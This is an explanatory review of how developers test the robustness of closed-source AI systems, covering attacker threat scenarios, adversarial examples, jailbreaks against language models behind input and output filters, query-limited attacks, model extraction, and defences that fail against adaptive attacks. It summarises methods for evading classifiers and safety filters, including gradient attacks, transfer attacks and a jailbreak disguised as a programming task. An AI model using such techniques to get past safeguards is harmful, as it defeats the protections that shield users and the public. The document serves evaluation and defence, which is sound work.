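# Testing the robustness of closed-source AI systems: which attackers to assume and what to disclose

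## Robustness, attackers and the two kinds of evaluation

The robustness of an AI system is how well it keeps behaving as intended when someone chooses inputs to make it fail. Developers and outside researchers measure it by attacking the system and recording which attacks work. They first tested simple programs such as spam filters, then image classifiers, and now also test large language models, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Many of these models are closed-source. The developer does not release the weights (the numbers learned in training that determine the model's output) or the internal design, and everyone else uses the model through a chat window or a connection for other software.

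Ordinary testing gives little information about robustness, because attackers do not pick their inputs at random. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye et al., 2019) gives the example of a system that fails once in a billion random inputs. A test on a million random inputs has just under a 0.1% chance of finding a failure, so the system would almost certainly look perfect. An attacker who searches for a failing input may still find one.

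A developer testing a closed-source system has a fixed amount of money and staff time, and what it learns from them depends on the threat scenario, meaning the goal, knowledge, access, budget and skill it assumes an attacker has. Testers who have the weights and a full description of the defences will probably find weaknesses faster, but some of these will be ones that nobody with an ordinary account could find or use today. Testers who have only a customer's access will produce results that better reflect current misuse, but they may miss a weakness that becomes serious once somebody leaks a detail of the defence or invents a better attack.

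The developer then has to write a report that customers, regulators and attackers may all read. A regulator needs to know how the testers measured a success rate in order to check it, but describing the method may also save an attacker some work.

### Adversarial examples and jailbreaks

An image classifier takes a picture and returns a label. An adversarial example for such a classifier is a picture that someone has changed slightly to make the label wrong. In the usual illustration, from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014), Goodfellow and colleagues altered a photograph of a panda by adding a pattern too faint for a person to notice, and the classifier labelled the result a gibbon. Later surveys such as *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) reproduce the picture.

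The pattern was not random noise. Every pixel moves by the same small amount ε, up or down, whichever makes the classifier's output worse:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ J(θ, x, y))

Here x is the original picture, y its correct label, θ the weights, and J the loss, a number that grows as the output gets further from the correct label. The gradient ∇ₓJ gives the direction in which changing each pixel raises the loss, and the sign function keeps the direction and discards the size. Computing this takes only one backward pass through the network. A maxout network, one type of neural network, got 89.4% of the altered pictures wrong, with an average confidence of 97.6%. But because the formula includes θ, an attacker who lacks the weights cannot compute the pattern directly and needs another method.

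Carlini and colleagues limit the attacker to altered pictures within a distance ε of the original, on the assumption that so small a change leaves the true label as it was. A claim of robustness has to state ε, because a classifier that withstands changes of one size may fail when they are twice as large. The limit does not suit every task. For example, someone disguising a malicious program can change as much of it as they like, provided that it still does its damage.

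Most requests to a language model have no single correct answer, so researchers test robustness on requests that the developer wants the model to refuse. A jailbreak is an input or technique that gets a model to give help its safeguards should block. Safeguards are any measures against misuse, such as trained refusals, filters on inputs and outputs, account checks and monitoring.

Gandalf, an online game from the security company Lakera, is a harmless version of the same contest. *Gandalf the Red* (Pfister, Volhejn and colleagues, 2025) explains that the model's system prompt (the instructions that come before the user's message) contains a password and an order not to reveal it, and the player tries to write a message that gets the password out. In the version that *Foundation Model Self-Play* (2025) describes, the player sends one message per round and has to guess the password from the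 single reply, while separate checks inspect both the message and the reply. A leaked password shows that the attack worked, which is often hard to determine with real jailbreaks.

### The model and the system around it

In a deployed product, the model is usually one of several layers. The developer may first check who the customer is. An input filter, often a smaller language model, can then block the customer's message. If the message gets through, the model either refuses or writes an answer, which an output filter can also block. Afterwards, the developer can search the logs for accounts that repeatedly try to bypass the safeguards and ban them. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, lists these measures, along with limits on how many queries a user can send.

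Other defences include cleaning the training data, rewriting the user's prompt before it reaches the model, steering the model while it generates text, and having a second model revise the answer (*CASCADE Against Jailbreaks*, 2026). The British AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* sorts safeguards by purpose. System safeguards stop attackers who have access from getting harmful behaviour out of the system, access safeguards keep attackers from getting access, and maintenance safeguards keep the other two working as new jailbreaks appear.

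Testing only the model covers just one of these layers. In *Jailbreaking Attacks vs. Content Safety Filters*, Xin, Chen and colleagues (2025) write the path of a prompt P as Filter(LLM(Filter(P))). They count a jailbreak as successful only if the prompt passes the input filter, the answer passes the output filter, and the answer is harmful.

An attack's success rate can differ greatly between a bare model and the same model behind a filter. Xin and colleagues tried ten published jailbreak methods on seven models, using 417 harmful requests, and checked which prompts and answers each of six available filters would have flagged. Without a filter, one method drew a harmful answer from GPT-4 Turbo, by now an old OpenAI model, on 97% of the requests. Five of the six filters would have caught practically all of those attempts, and the sixth would have let 47% through. Another method, which disguises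 the request as a programming task, worked on only 54% of the requests against the bare model, but 47% of its attempts got past OpenAI's own moderation filter. A developer who relies on that filter but tests only the model may worry about the wrong attack.

A pass rate counts every attempt that the filter did not flag, including attempts that the model refused, so it is not the rate at which the whole system failed. For the programming disguise, 54% of requests fooled the model and 47% passed the filter, so anywhere from 1% to 47% could have done both. PromptGuard, a filter with an excellent record against jailbreaks, also flagged every harmless prompt in a separate check, which would make it useless in a product. LlamaGuard, a filter from Meta, flagged 6% of them. The researchers also assembled the combinations of model and filter themselves, so the results do not describe any company's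 product.

The study's most serious limit is that most of these attacks were not designed to get past filters. An adaptive attack, designed or adjusted for the particular defence, might do much better. NIST warns that filters can themselves be attacked and may fail on the same inputs as the model they protect. The study is therefore good evidence that filters stop many older jailbreaks, but much weaker evidence about how they perform against an attacker who expects them.

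### What the attacker can see

Researchers sort tests by how much the attacker knows. In a full-knowledge (white-box) test, the attacker has the weights and knows the defence. NIST's definition also gives the attacker the training data. NIST concedes that these are very strong assumptions, but says the main reason to make them is to show how a system holds up in the worst case. In a partial-knowledge (grey-box) test, the attacker knows some of the internals, such as the architecture without the weights, or the scores that a filter assigns. In a query-only (black-box) test, the attacker sees only what the interface returns.

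Interfaces vary considerably in how much they return. Some image classifiers give a confidence score for each label. An attacker can then alter a picture slightly, see whether the score for the correct label falls, and so estimate the gradient without having the weights. Other interfaces return only the winning label, so the attacker has to search for the point where the label flips. Even so, NIST reports that recent query-only methods can evade classifiers with typically fewer than 1,000 queries. Language model interfaces differ in whether they let users change settings such as the randomness of the output, and whether they return the probabilities behind each word.

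A query-only attacker can also use a transfer attack, which is built on a surrogate model and then used on the target. The surrogate may be a model the attacker has trained to imitate the target, or an open-weight model, whose weights anyone can download. The attacker can apply the gradient formula to the surrogate, and the resulting picture or prompt sometimes works on the target too. One explanation NIST reports is that different models learn partly overlapping boundaries between labels. Keeping the weights secret therefore makes gradient methods less reliable against a closed-source system but does not rule them out.

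An attacker with little access can still adapt. Gandalf's players saw only replies and refusals, but they could use each response to change their next message. A tester who has the model's weights does not necessarily run a demanding test. Carlini and colleagues argue that running existing attacks with their default settings is not enough, even if those attacks were strong against earlier defences, because their inventors tuned them to those defences.

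The argument for assuming that attackers know the defence goes back to the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs, who wrote in 1883 that a cipher should stay secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key. Carlini and colleagues apply this principle to machine learning. They say a developer should assume attackers know how the defence works, and should keep secret only limited information that is easy to replace and that nobody can extract by querying the system. A large model's weights are hard to replace, which is one reason the comparison with ciphers may be limited.

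Whatever access they have, testers usually report an attack success rate, and readers need to know how it was calculated. Xin and colleagues divide the number of requests that drew a harmful answer by the number of harmful requests. Pfister and colleagues instead report an attacker failure rate, the share of attackers who never succeed, however often they try. This equals one minus the usual success rate only if each attacker tries once. The choice of measure matters a lot when attackers are persistent. If each attempt has a 1% chance of working, independently of the others, about 63% of attackers who try a hundred times will succeed at least once.

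Evaluators also have to decide what counts as a successful attack. According to *How Real is Your Jailbreak?* (2026), earlier grading methods systematically overstate how often jailbreaks work because they count an answer as a success if it contains harmful content, even when it has strayed from what the attacker asked for. Two studies can report different success rates for the same attack on the same model because one used a stricter grader.

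### Three questions behind "private" and "public"

Calling an evaluation private or public can describe who does the testing, what access the tester has, or who sees the procedure and the results. *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World* (2020) starts from the principle that a system's designers should not be the only ones to judge its security, and describes two schools of thought about how to achieve this. One favors publishing the internals so that anyone can look for flaws, and the other relies on private auditing and internal testing. These approaches differ in several of these respects at once. Publishing the internals brings in more testers and also gives them deeper access, whereas an auditor under contract can have the same deep access and report only to the client.

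The terms "private" and "public" are clearer if they refer only to who can see an evaluation's procedure and results, not to who did the testing or what access they had. In a private evaluation, only the developer and those it chooses to tell can see the procedure and full results. In a public evaluation, both are published in enough detail for others to check.

Gandalf is an example of testing by outsiders with shallow access and open results. Lakera ran the game and chose the defences, but the attackers were members of the public who could only send messages and read replies. Pfister and colleagues then publicly released a dataset of 279,000 attacks.

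In the reverse arrangement, a developer might invite an outside organisation to test a model before release, and give its staff the filter's scores and a copy of the model without trained refusals. In return, the organisation would agree to publish only a short summary. The AI Security Institute's advice to developers leaves room for something like this. The Institute recommends having third parties gather or assess the evidence, accepts that some details are commercially sensitive and need not go to everyone involved, and sees value in publishing a version, redacted if necessary. The testers would be independent and know far more than any customer could find out, but the evaluation would still be private. A customer who read the summary could not repeat the test, and might not even learn how much access the testers had.

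## Choosing which attackers to test against

A report that describes a test as "query-only" leaves most of the threat scenario unspecified. Two attackers who see only what the interface returns may have different goals, different numbers of accounts and different models to practise on. The label does not even specify how much an attacker knows. *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2022) compares how published security papers define "black-box", "grey-box" and "white-box" attackers and finds that the definitions conflict. Co and colleagues gave their black-box attacker no similar training data, while Suya and colleagues gave theirs a ready-trained model for the same task. Hui and colleagues' grey-box attacker knew about as much as Shan and colleagues' white-box attacker. The paper recommends dropping the "box" terms and stating, for each component of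 the system, whether the attacker's knowledge is perfect, limited or zero.

### The parts of a threat scenario

The attacker's goal determines what a test should count as a success. Someone posting a banned picture only needs the classifier to miss it, but someone who wants a photograph of skiers labelled "dog" must cause one particular error, which is harder. Some attackers can succeed without causing any error. Apruzzese and colleagues describe an attack in which Nassi and colleagues made real self-driving cars stop by showing them flat images of people. The cars responded as their developers had intended, so a test that counted only wrong labels would have missed the attack.

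An attacker may know some parts of a system, such as its weights, architecture, training data or defence, and not others. A former employee may know the defence in detail but have no copy of the weights. If a company puts an open-weight model behind a private filter, anyone can get the weights but few people know how the filter works. An attacker who knows a classifier perfectly, but not how the system resizes pictures beforehand, still has only limited knowledge of the system.

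An attacker who holds a language model's weights can also retrain it. Wang, Knight and colleagues (2025), in *A Red Teaming Roadmap Towards System-Level Safety*, argue that a realistic scenario with open access to the weights should include fine-tuning, because a few rounds of it generally break the safeguards. They accept that developers may still learn something from attacking their own model with full access before releasing it behind an interface.

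An interface that returns neither scores nor labels may still show that the system blocked a request, but some attackers learn less than that. According to Apruzzese and colleagues, Facebook checks a suspected spam post in four layers, which look for automation, fake or stolen accounts, unusual activity and finally prohibited content. A spammer whose post disappears usually cannot tell which layer caught it. Facebook may also ban the user, ask them to prove they are human, or do nothing for a while, and it may respond differently to the same post at different times.

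The scenario should limit the number of queries and accounts. Wang and colleagues point out that a developer can ban users and patch the model, so an attack that relies on unlimited queries and doesn't hide its purpose is unrealistic against a closed-source system. They also want chatbot tests to cover whole conversations, since models trained to resist single-message jailbreaks remain highly vulnerable over several turns.

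Attackers can spend money on queries, accounts, computing and other people's work. Their skill includes knowledge of the subject as well as of machine learning. For example, someone disguising a phishing page, which imitates a real website to steal passwords, needs to know how web pages work.

Attackers may also be free to use a competitor's model. A spammer has to beat the image filter on the website they are targeting, but someone looking for dangerous information can ask whichever capable model has the weakest safeguards. CBS News, in *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*, reports that users can remove an open-weight model's safeguards and run it on their own hardware, where the developer cannot monitor how they use it. Moonshot, a Chinese AI company, says its open-weight Kimi K3 trails the best closed models overall but beats some of them in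 certain areas. A developer should therefore focus its misuse tests on help that attackers could not easily get elsewhere.

### Putting limits on queries

Query-only research often assumed an attacker who could send any number of pictures and read the probability of every label. Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018), in *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information*, gave one of the first formal statements of more realistic limits. They defined three settings:

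- **Query-limited:** the attacker sees every probability but can send only a fixed number of queries.
- **Partial-information:** the interface returns scores for only the top few labels, or for just one.
- **Label-only:** the interface returns labels in order of likelihood, without scores. Brendel and colleagues studied the case of a single label at about the same time.

The attacks targeted InceptionV3, a classifier that labels 78% of ordinary pictures correctly. Each attack had to make the classifier give a randomly chosen wrong label while keeping the altered picture within ε = 0.05 of the original. When the attacker could see every probability, the attack worked on 99.2% of 1,000 pictures and took a median of 11,550 queries. When the attacker could see only the top label and its score, the attack worked on 93.6% and took a median of 49,624 queries. With the top label alone, it worked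 on 90% of 100 pictures, but the median rose to 2.7 million queries.

With the scores hidden, the attacker needed more than two hundred times as many queries, and the success rate fell by about nine percentage points. The extra queries are needed to estimate the missing score. The attack makes many small random changes to a picture and counts how often the model still returns the attacker's target label.

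Ilyas and colleagues report that Clarifai at the time charged at least $2.40 per 1,000 queries beyond the first 2,500 for its image-screening interface. At that rate, the three medians come to roughly $28, $119 and $6,500 per picture. Someone who wants to publish one valuable picture might pay the highest of these prices, but a spammer with thousands of pictures would not.

These experiments ran against a classifier with no rate limits and no monitoring for suspicious traffic. The researchers also got Google's commercial image-labelling service to call a picture of skiers a dog, using a larger change (ε = 0.1), but they gave no success rate for this demonstration. The query counts are also out of date, because the newer methods NIST describes usually need fewer than 1,000 queries. *Simple and Efficient Hard Label Black-box Adversarial Attacks* (2020) gives each picture a query budget and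 counts an attack that exhausts it as a failure. A developer can set that budget to match what its own service allows.

### Research attacks and recorded attacks

Apruzzese and colleagues reviewed all 88 papers on attacks against machine learning, or defences against them, that four leading security conferences published from 2019 to 2021. Of these, 89% covered only neural networks, 20% included experiments on real systems and 27% did not mention costs. The researchers also searched the AI Incident Database, which then held over 1,600 reports of real incidents, and found only two results for "evasion" and six for "adversarial machine learning". Grosse and colleagues later collected 32 security incidents in *When Your AI Becomes a Target* (2024) and traced many of them to organisations that had not followed ordinary security practice.

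Apruzzese and colleagues looked for unreported attacks in the logs of a commercial phishing detector. In July 2022 the detector marked 9,174 pages as uncertain and passed them to human analysts. The researchers went through about 4,600 of these until they had found 100 that might be adversarial examples. Most of the tricks were simple and didn't require computing a gradient. Attackers had changed the style of the company's name on 25 pages, blurred the logo on 23 and cropped it on 20, and some had left the name out.

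The researchers admit that they cannot prove how a given page was made. Their sample also contains only pages that the detector was uncertain about, so the analysts would not have seen an attack that led the detector to classify a page as safe with high confidence. The study shows that simple tricks were common and sometimes worked, but it cannot show that sophisticated attacks were rare.

A phishing competition in 2021 gave better evidence about the effort an attack takes. Contestants had 42 days to disguise ten phishing pages from seven detectors, each of which returned a probability. Four teams succeeded with every page against every detector, using 320, 343, 608 and 9,982 queries. The team that used 320 consisted of two specialists from the security company Kaspersky, who made their last submission on the final day. The contestant who used 608 worked alone and finished on day 12. The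 team that used 9,982 had probably automated the work and spent little effort. The winning Kaspersky team waited to see how others were doing, so 42 days overstates their labour, but a developer who ranked these attacks by effort using query counts alone would still get the order wrong.

Apruzzese and colleagues conclude that a threat scenario should include the costs to both sides. The developer first estimates roughly how likely an attack is by comparing its cost with the attacker's gain, then combines that likelihood with the damage to estimate the risk. A defence is worth building if it costs little compared with the risk it removes. The cost estimate should include working time, which the researchers suggest measuring from the history of the attack's code, although this measure is imperfect. Konstantin Berlin, head of AI at the security company Sophos, wrote in 2022 that the expensive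 part for a criminal business is engineering a tool that produces varied attacks with no obvious signature, rather than calculating an adversarial example.

Cost-driven scenarios direct money towards attacks that customers are likely to suffer. However, the estimates of likelihood are based on few recorded attacks, and they can become outdated. An attack that takes a specialist six weeks takes everyone else much less effort once the specialist publishes a working program. Apruzzese and colleagues argue that companies can reasonably start with the common threats because they cannot afford to test everything, but they do not want researchers to stop studying attackers with perfect knowledge.

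### What access deployed systems give

If attackers seldom get the access that researchers assume, a developer needs to know what access is normal. In *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (2024), Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues describe their April to July 2023 survey of 271 people who worked with AI in industry. They asked whether a third party could access the training data, the model, its inputs or its outputs.

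The most common arrangement, described by 32.8% of participants, let outsiders only send queries and see the results. Another 25.1% described systems that gave outsiders no access. Only 4.1% described a system that outsiders could both query and inspect, which a full-knowledge attack on a classifier requires, while 34.6% described one open to query-only attacks. These are percentages of the whole sample, including the quarter who left at least one of the four access questions blank. Among those who answered all four, about 44% allowed queries and results.

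Research on query-only attacks concentrated on a range of query limits that few deployed systems used. Some 36.5% of systems allowed outsiders no queries, about 16% allowed fewer than 100, about 16% set no limit, and only 4.8% allowed between 100 and 1,000. Yet the attacks in eight of the query-only papers that Grosse and colleagues used for comparison needed between 100 and 1,000 queries, and those in only two needed fewer than 100.

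The survey is a limited guide for a company selling access to a large language model. The researchers excluded people who said they only used products such as ChatGPT, and most participants worked for companies headquartered in Europe or North America. Many of the systems seem to have been internal. The answers are also self-reported, so they cover only access that the staff knew about. The final questionnaire had no question about whether interfaces returned confidence scores, which made a big difference in Ilyas and colleagues' experiments.

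Grosse and colleagues found no link between how much participants knew about security and how much access their systems allowed. They suggest business models or the type of application may explain the differences in access. They also warn against basing a security assessment on a setting that someone can easily change. A company that allows 100 queries today may allow a million next year because a large customer asks for it, and a test that assumed 100 would then be out of date.

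### How attackers' knowledge grows after release

Attackers can also learn more while the system stays the same. An engineer who leaves the company still knows the architecture, the filter's threshold and the weaknesses found in earlier tests, even after the company cancels the engineer's password. A leaked design document can give the same information to thousands of people.

In model extraction, an attacker sends many queries, records the answers and trains a copy on them. The copy can serve as a surrogate for transfer attacks, although these are unreliable. Ilyas and colleagues cite an attack by Liu and colleagues on Clarifai's image classifier. Liu and colleagues used a group of existing models as surrogates and sent the classifier no queries while preparing the attack. Only 18% of the images they built to produce a particular label did so on Clarifai's classifier.

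Recent accusations show how many queries a well-funded organisation might send. In February 2026 Anthropic alleged that the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax had generated over 16 million exchanges with its model Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts (Fortune, 2026). Anthropic said they were using distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs. In June it accused operators affiliated with Alibaba of a similar campaign, with more than 28.8 million exchanges through almost 25,000 accounts between April 22 and June 5, according to a news item on the site of the exchange operator Euronext. Alibaba did not immediately respond to a request for comment. The US National Security Agency, the FBI and the country's cybersecurity agency have since issued a joint advisory on such campaigns, which names six Chinese companies, according to CyberScoop.

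If the June figures are right, each account averaged about 26 exchanges a day. Many ordinary customers use a chatbot that much, so a daily limit per account would have done little to stop the campaign. The alleged purpose was to copy Claude's abilities, and these reports don't show that anyone used the copies to attack its safeguards. A tester can still use the numbers as a guide to how many queries and accounts are available to a large company.

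An attacker would gain the most knowledge by stealing the model's weights. RAND, an American research organisation, has examined what developers would need to do to protect weights from a range of attackers. It concludes that if AI advances quickly, sufficient security may require substantial investment starting now.

A threat scenario needs a date and a list of events that would make the developer test again. For example, a developer might write in October that it knows of no outsider who has the weights or the filter's design, and that it will rely on this assumption for six months. It would retest sooner if someone with detailed knowledge left for a competitor, if it found signs of an extraction campaign in its logs, if a similar open-weight model appeared, or if it began returning scores to customers.

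### Dividing a testing budget

Suppose that a developer puts the chance that an attacker holds stolen weights at 2%. An attacker with the weights succeeds 90% of the time. Any other attacker has to work through the interface and succeeds 4% of the time. The overall success rate is

0.02 × 0.90 + 0.98 × 0.04 = 0.018 + 0.0392 = 0.0572

or about 5.7%. Stolen weights account for 0.018 of the 0.0572, which is 31% of all successes, although they are present in only one case in fifty. A developer who tested only through the interface would report 4% and miss nearly a third of the problem. One who ran only the full-knowledge test would report 90%, about sixteen times the true figure.

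How to divide the budget depends on the 2%. The table assumes that a round of testing and repairs can halve whichever success rate the developer works on.

| Chance that the attacker has the weights | Overall success rate | Share due to stolen weights | Gain from halving interface success | Gain from halving success with weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 4.4% | 10% | 2.0 points | 0.2 points |
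| 2% | 5.7% | 31% | 2.0 points | 0.9 points |
| 4.3% | 7.7% | 50% | 1.9 points | 1.9 points |
| 10% | 12.6% | 71% | 1.8 points | 4.5 points |
| 20% | 21.2% | 85% | 1.6 points | 9.0 points |

The interface test should get the larger share of the budget if the chance that an attacker has the weights is below about 4.3%, and the full-knowledge test should if the chance is higher. The general threshold is b/(a + b), where a is the attack success rate with the weights and b is the rate without them. At 2%, work on the interface brings more than twice the benefit of work on full-knowledge attacks.

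The assumption that both kinds of repair work equally well favors the full-knowledge test. If repairs could bring the 90% down only to 80%, the tipping point would rise from 4.3% to about 17%. The developer might then do better to protect the weights, because cutting the chance of theft from 2% to 1% lowers overall success by 0.9 points, as much as halving the thief's success rate would. Protecting the weights matters especially for language models. Someone who steals a language model can run it privately with no filter and train away its refusals, whereas someone who steals an image filter's weights still has to get pictures past the live service, where repairs can stop them.

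Other considerations favour the full-knowledge test. If an attack with stolen weights did ten times as much damage as one through the interface, it would account for 82% of the expected damage even if the probability of theft were only 2%. A full-knowledge test may also uncover weaknesses that interface users could eventually find for themselves. Nobody can measure the probability of theft well, and a developer who can only place it between 1% and 10% does not know which side of the tipping point it is on. That developer has good reason to split its budget between the two tests.

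### Five scenarios for an image-screening service

A hypothetical company screens pictures for other websites. A website sends each upload to the service, which returns a score for prohibited content, and the website blocks any picture whose score is too high. Ordinary users see only whether their picture appears. The budgets below are illustrative, and a real company would replace them with figures from its own prices and logs.

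| Attacker and goal | Knowledge and feedback | Budget and skill | Test to run | Reason to retest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Casual user who wants one banned picture to appear | Knows nothing about the classifier; sees whether the picture appears | Ten uploads from one account; no special skill | Query-only test of the whole upload process with simple edits, reporting the share of users who succeed within ten tries | Moderators notice a new kind of edit |
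| Spam business that wants thousands of pictures to appear | Knows the rules from experience; sees whether each picture appears | Thousands of accounts; paid staff with some programming skill | Query-only test with account checks and rate limits active, reporting the cost per published picture | Accounts become cheaper, or logs show a coordinated campaign |
| Dishonest client who wants to sell a way past the filter | Has no internal details; sees the exact score | 50,000 queries; a skilled researcher | Query-only test with scores, repeated without them to measure how much they help | The company changes what the interface returns |
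| Former engineer who wants to help spammers | Knows the architecture, preprocessing and threshold but lacks the weights; sees whether each picture appears | Several months; expert skill and public surrogate models | Partial-knowledge test with adaptive and transfer attacks | Another engineer leaves, or a design document leaks |
| Thief who wants reliable access to every client site | Has the weights and the full design; still has to upload through a client site | Large budget; a team of experts | Full-knowledge test, followed by a check that the resulting pictures pass the live service | The company finds signs of a break-in or raises its estimate of the chance of theft |

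## Testing with full knowledge of the system

Many researchers recommend full-knowledge tests even for systems whose weights have never left the company. They argue that a defence that stops an attacker who knows everything will also stop one who knows less, so a developer can run one demanding test instead of one for each attacker. The reasoning is sound, but real tests often don't meet the conditions it depends on.

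### The worst-case argument

Suppose that the target, the attacker's goal and the limit on changes to the input (such as ε) all stay the same. Let S(a) be the success rate of an attack a, meaning the share of pictures or harmful requests on which it works. Let Q be the set of attacks that a query-only attacker could carry out, and F the set that an attacker with full knowledge could carry out. The argument has three premises:

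1. Every attack in Q is also in F. Someone who has the weights can run a private copy of the system, ignore the weights and send it the same queries as anyone else.
2. An attack works equally often whoever carries it out.
3. The highest value in a set is at least as high as the highest value in any part of that set.

It follows that

max{S(a) : a ∈ Q} ≤ max{S(a) : a ∈ F}

If a developer could show that the best attack with full knowledge of the system succeeds 5% of the time, no query-only attack could succeed more often. Carlini and colleagues point out that the reverse does not hold. If the best query-only attack succeeded 5% of the time, the best full-knowledge attack could still succeed anywhere from 5% to 100% of the time.

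The first premise also requires the full-knowledge attacker to have at least as much time, computing power and skill as the attacker who knows less. Two testers who have a chatbot's weights for a week may not think of a message that one of its million customers will eventually try.

A bigger problem is that testers can rarely calculate the right-hand side. They run one attack, t, from F and measure S(t), which may be far below the maximum. A result of 5% means that the worst case is at least 5%, but it puts no upper limit on what a better attack could achieve, and that attack might be query-only.

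A mathematical proof can supply an upper limit. For some image classifiers, researchers can prove that no change smaller than ε to a given picture will alter its label. These methods often worked only on networks designed for the purpose when Carlini and colleagues reviewed them in 2019. The proofs also covered only the specific pictures the researchers had checked.

The inequality also assumes a single target, and a model with filters, preprocessing and query limits is a different target from the model alone. If the extra layers only block requests, a ceiling for the model still holds for the whole system, although it may be much too high, but if a layer changes the input, the ceiling may be too low. *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks* (Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues, 2018) cites a 2014 experiment in which Gu and Rigazio put a noise-removing network in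 front of a handwritten-digit classifier. The combination resisted attackers who did not know about the extra network, but it was more vulnerable than the classifier alone to attackers who did.

### Defences that defeat the test

Some defences make adversarial examples harder to find without getting rid of them. Uesato and colleagues call the resulting error in a test "obscurity". They start from the model's adversarial risk, which is its average loss when every picture undergoes the worst change allowed:

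L = average over pictures of max ℓ(x′, y), where x′ is within ε of x

Testers can measure only L̂, the average loss on the altered pictures that their own attack finds. Obscurity is L − L̂. If the loss ℓ is 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one, L is the share of pictures that some permitted change can make the classifier get wrong. If a classifier keeps 75% accuracy under one attack, L̂ is 0.25. If a better attack then brings the accuracy down to zero, L is 1 and the obscurity was 0.75.

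Uesato and colleagues repeated the original tests of five defences and then tried attacks that took each defence into account.

| Defence | Accuracy under the original type of attack | Accuracy under the new attack | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| PixelDefend, which cleans pictures with a generative model | 75% | About 10% | Estimated the gradient from the system's outputs |
| JPEG compression before classification | 15% | 0% | Estimated the gradient from the system's outputs |
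| Denoising network | 75% | 0% | Computed the gradient through the denoiser and classifier together |
| Random resizing and padding | 36% | About 1% | Averaged the gradient over many random choices |
| Adversarial training, which trains the model on adversarial examples | 47% | No lower | Found no better attack |

The tests in the first and last rows used small pictures from CIFAR-10 and allowed changes of up to 8 brightness levels out of 255. The others used larger pictures from ImageNet and allowed changes of up to 2 levels, so the results can't be used to rank the defences.

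PixelDefend cleans each picture in many small steps, and the gradient shrinks to almost nothing when testers compute it back through all of them. Gradient attacks then fail, although the adversarial examples still exist. Uesato and colleagues avoided this problem with a gradient-free attack, which estimates the gradient from the system's scores, as a query-only attacker would.

The denoising network won a 2017 competition against more than 100 attacks, whose inventors did not know which defence they would face. Its developers also reported a "white-box" test, but this was really a transfer attack, because they built the altered pictures to fool the classifier without the denoiser. When Uesato and colleagues treated the denoiser and classifier as a single network, an ordinary gradient attack worked on every picture. The competition result is still evidence about attackers who know nothing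 of the defence.

The researchers also tried a detector that flags pictures to which a generative model assigns a low probability. It flagged 99.7% of adversarial examples and only 1% of normal pictures. They then changed the attack to look for pictures that were both wrongly labelled and assigned a high probability, and the detector flagged none of them.

The table shows that a defence's good score can come almost entirely from a poor choice of attack. It doesn't show how often defences fail in general, since Uesato and colleagues picked four of the five because they already suspected a problem. The experiments are also eight years old and used image classifiers that were small by today's standards.

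### Checking the attack

If a query-only attack beats a full-knowledge one, the testers have not yet found the best full-knowledge attack, which must do at least as well. Carlini and colleagues advise them to look at the pictures on which only the query-only attack worked and find out why the other attack failed. An adversarially trained model passed this check in 2018. The gradient-free attack left it with 51% accuracy, compared with 47% for the gradient attack. Only 0.2% of pictures fooled the model under the gradient-free attack but not under the gradient attack.

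The same reasoning applies to language models. If customers are jailbreaking a chatbot by hand but the developer's automated search finds nothing, even with full access to the weights, the search is flawed.

Carlini and colleagues recommend several other checks:

- Increase ε. The success rate should rise, and with no limit it should reach 100%. If brightness runs from 0 to 1, a change of 0.5 per pixel can turn any picture solid grey, so no classifier could do better than guess.
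- Run the attack for longer. If doubling the number of steps raises the success rate, the attack had not finished. A thousand steps are usually enough for common image datasets, but one defence required a million.
- Attack a similar model without the defence. An attack that fails there too is probably faulty.
- If the defence makes random choices, fix them to one value and attack again. The attack should now succeed.
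- Try random noise, at least 10,000 samples for each picture. It should succeed less often than the gradient attack.
- Count a picture as a failure if any of the attacks works on it. Two attacks that each work on 30 pictures out of 100 could together work on as many as 60.

They also warn against relying on the one-step attack behind the panda picture, which its inventors never intended as a strong test. An attack that takes many steps should always do better, and testers should investigate if it doesn't.

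Carlini and colleagues acknowledge that a defence can pass all these checks and still be useless, and they ask readers not to follow the list mechanically. They compiled it from mistakes researchers had made by February 2019, mostly in work on images. Some items need adapting for language models, because a tester can't change a word by a small amount ε as they can a pixel's value.

### An attacker who knows the training process

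*Random Spiking and Systematic Evaluation of Defenses Against Adversarial Examples* (Ge, Chau and colleagues, 2020) proposes a demanding kind of partial-knowledge test, called a "translucent-box" test. The attacker knows the architecture, the defence, the training algorithm and the type of training data, but not the weights. The former engineer at the image-screening company would be in roughly this position.

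The attacker can train surrogates with the same process and then mount a transfer attack. Researchers usually simulate this by building each altered picture on one surrogate and trying it on another model. Ge and colleagues argue that this makes defences look better than they are, because a determined attacker would train several surrogates and check each picture before using it.

Their stronger version needs 16 models trained in the same way. The testers build pictures that fool eight of them at once, try these on seven others, and keep only those that fool at least five of the seven. They then try the surviving pictures on the last model, which serves as the target. Ge and colleagues averaged the results over nine training methods and defences and found that, for the same amount of change, the surviving pictures were much more likely to fool the target than pictures built on a single surrogate.

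The success rate in this test counts only the pictures that the attacker chose to use, so it is not comparable with a rate over all pictures. This rate is useful to an attacker who needs a few pictures that are likely to work the first time. Someone who has to get one particular picture past the filter also needs to know how many pictures failed the check.

The test also helps explain why a defence works. If a defence does better in this test than in a full-knowledge test, the extra protection must come from randomness in training, since the attacker knows everything else. That protection would disappear if someone stole the weights. A developer could afford to run the test on a small input filter, but training 16 copies of a large language model would cost far too much.

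### The case against worst-case testing

The main objection to testing with full knowledge is that few attackers have it or come close. Eykholt, Ahmed and colleagues (2024) argue in *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* that the research standard gives attackers unrestricted access to the model and ignores every protection outside it. They found that all 31 defences against adversarial examples in a widely available IBM toolkit either filter the inputs or make the model more accurate under attack, and that none uses measures such as account bans. They also complain that reviewers reject useful but imperfect defences because someone might one day invent an attack against them.

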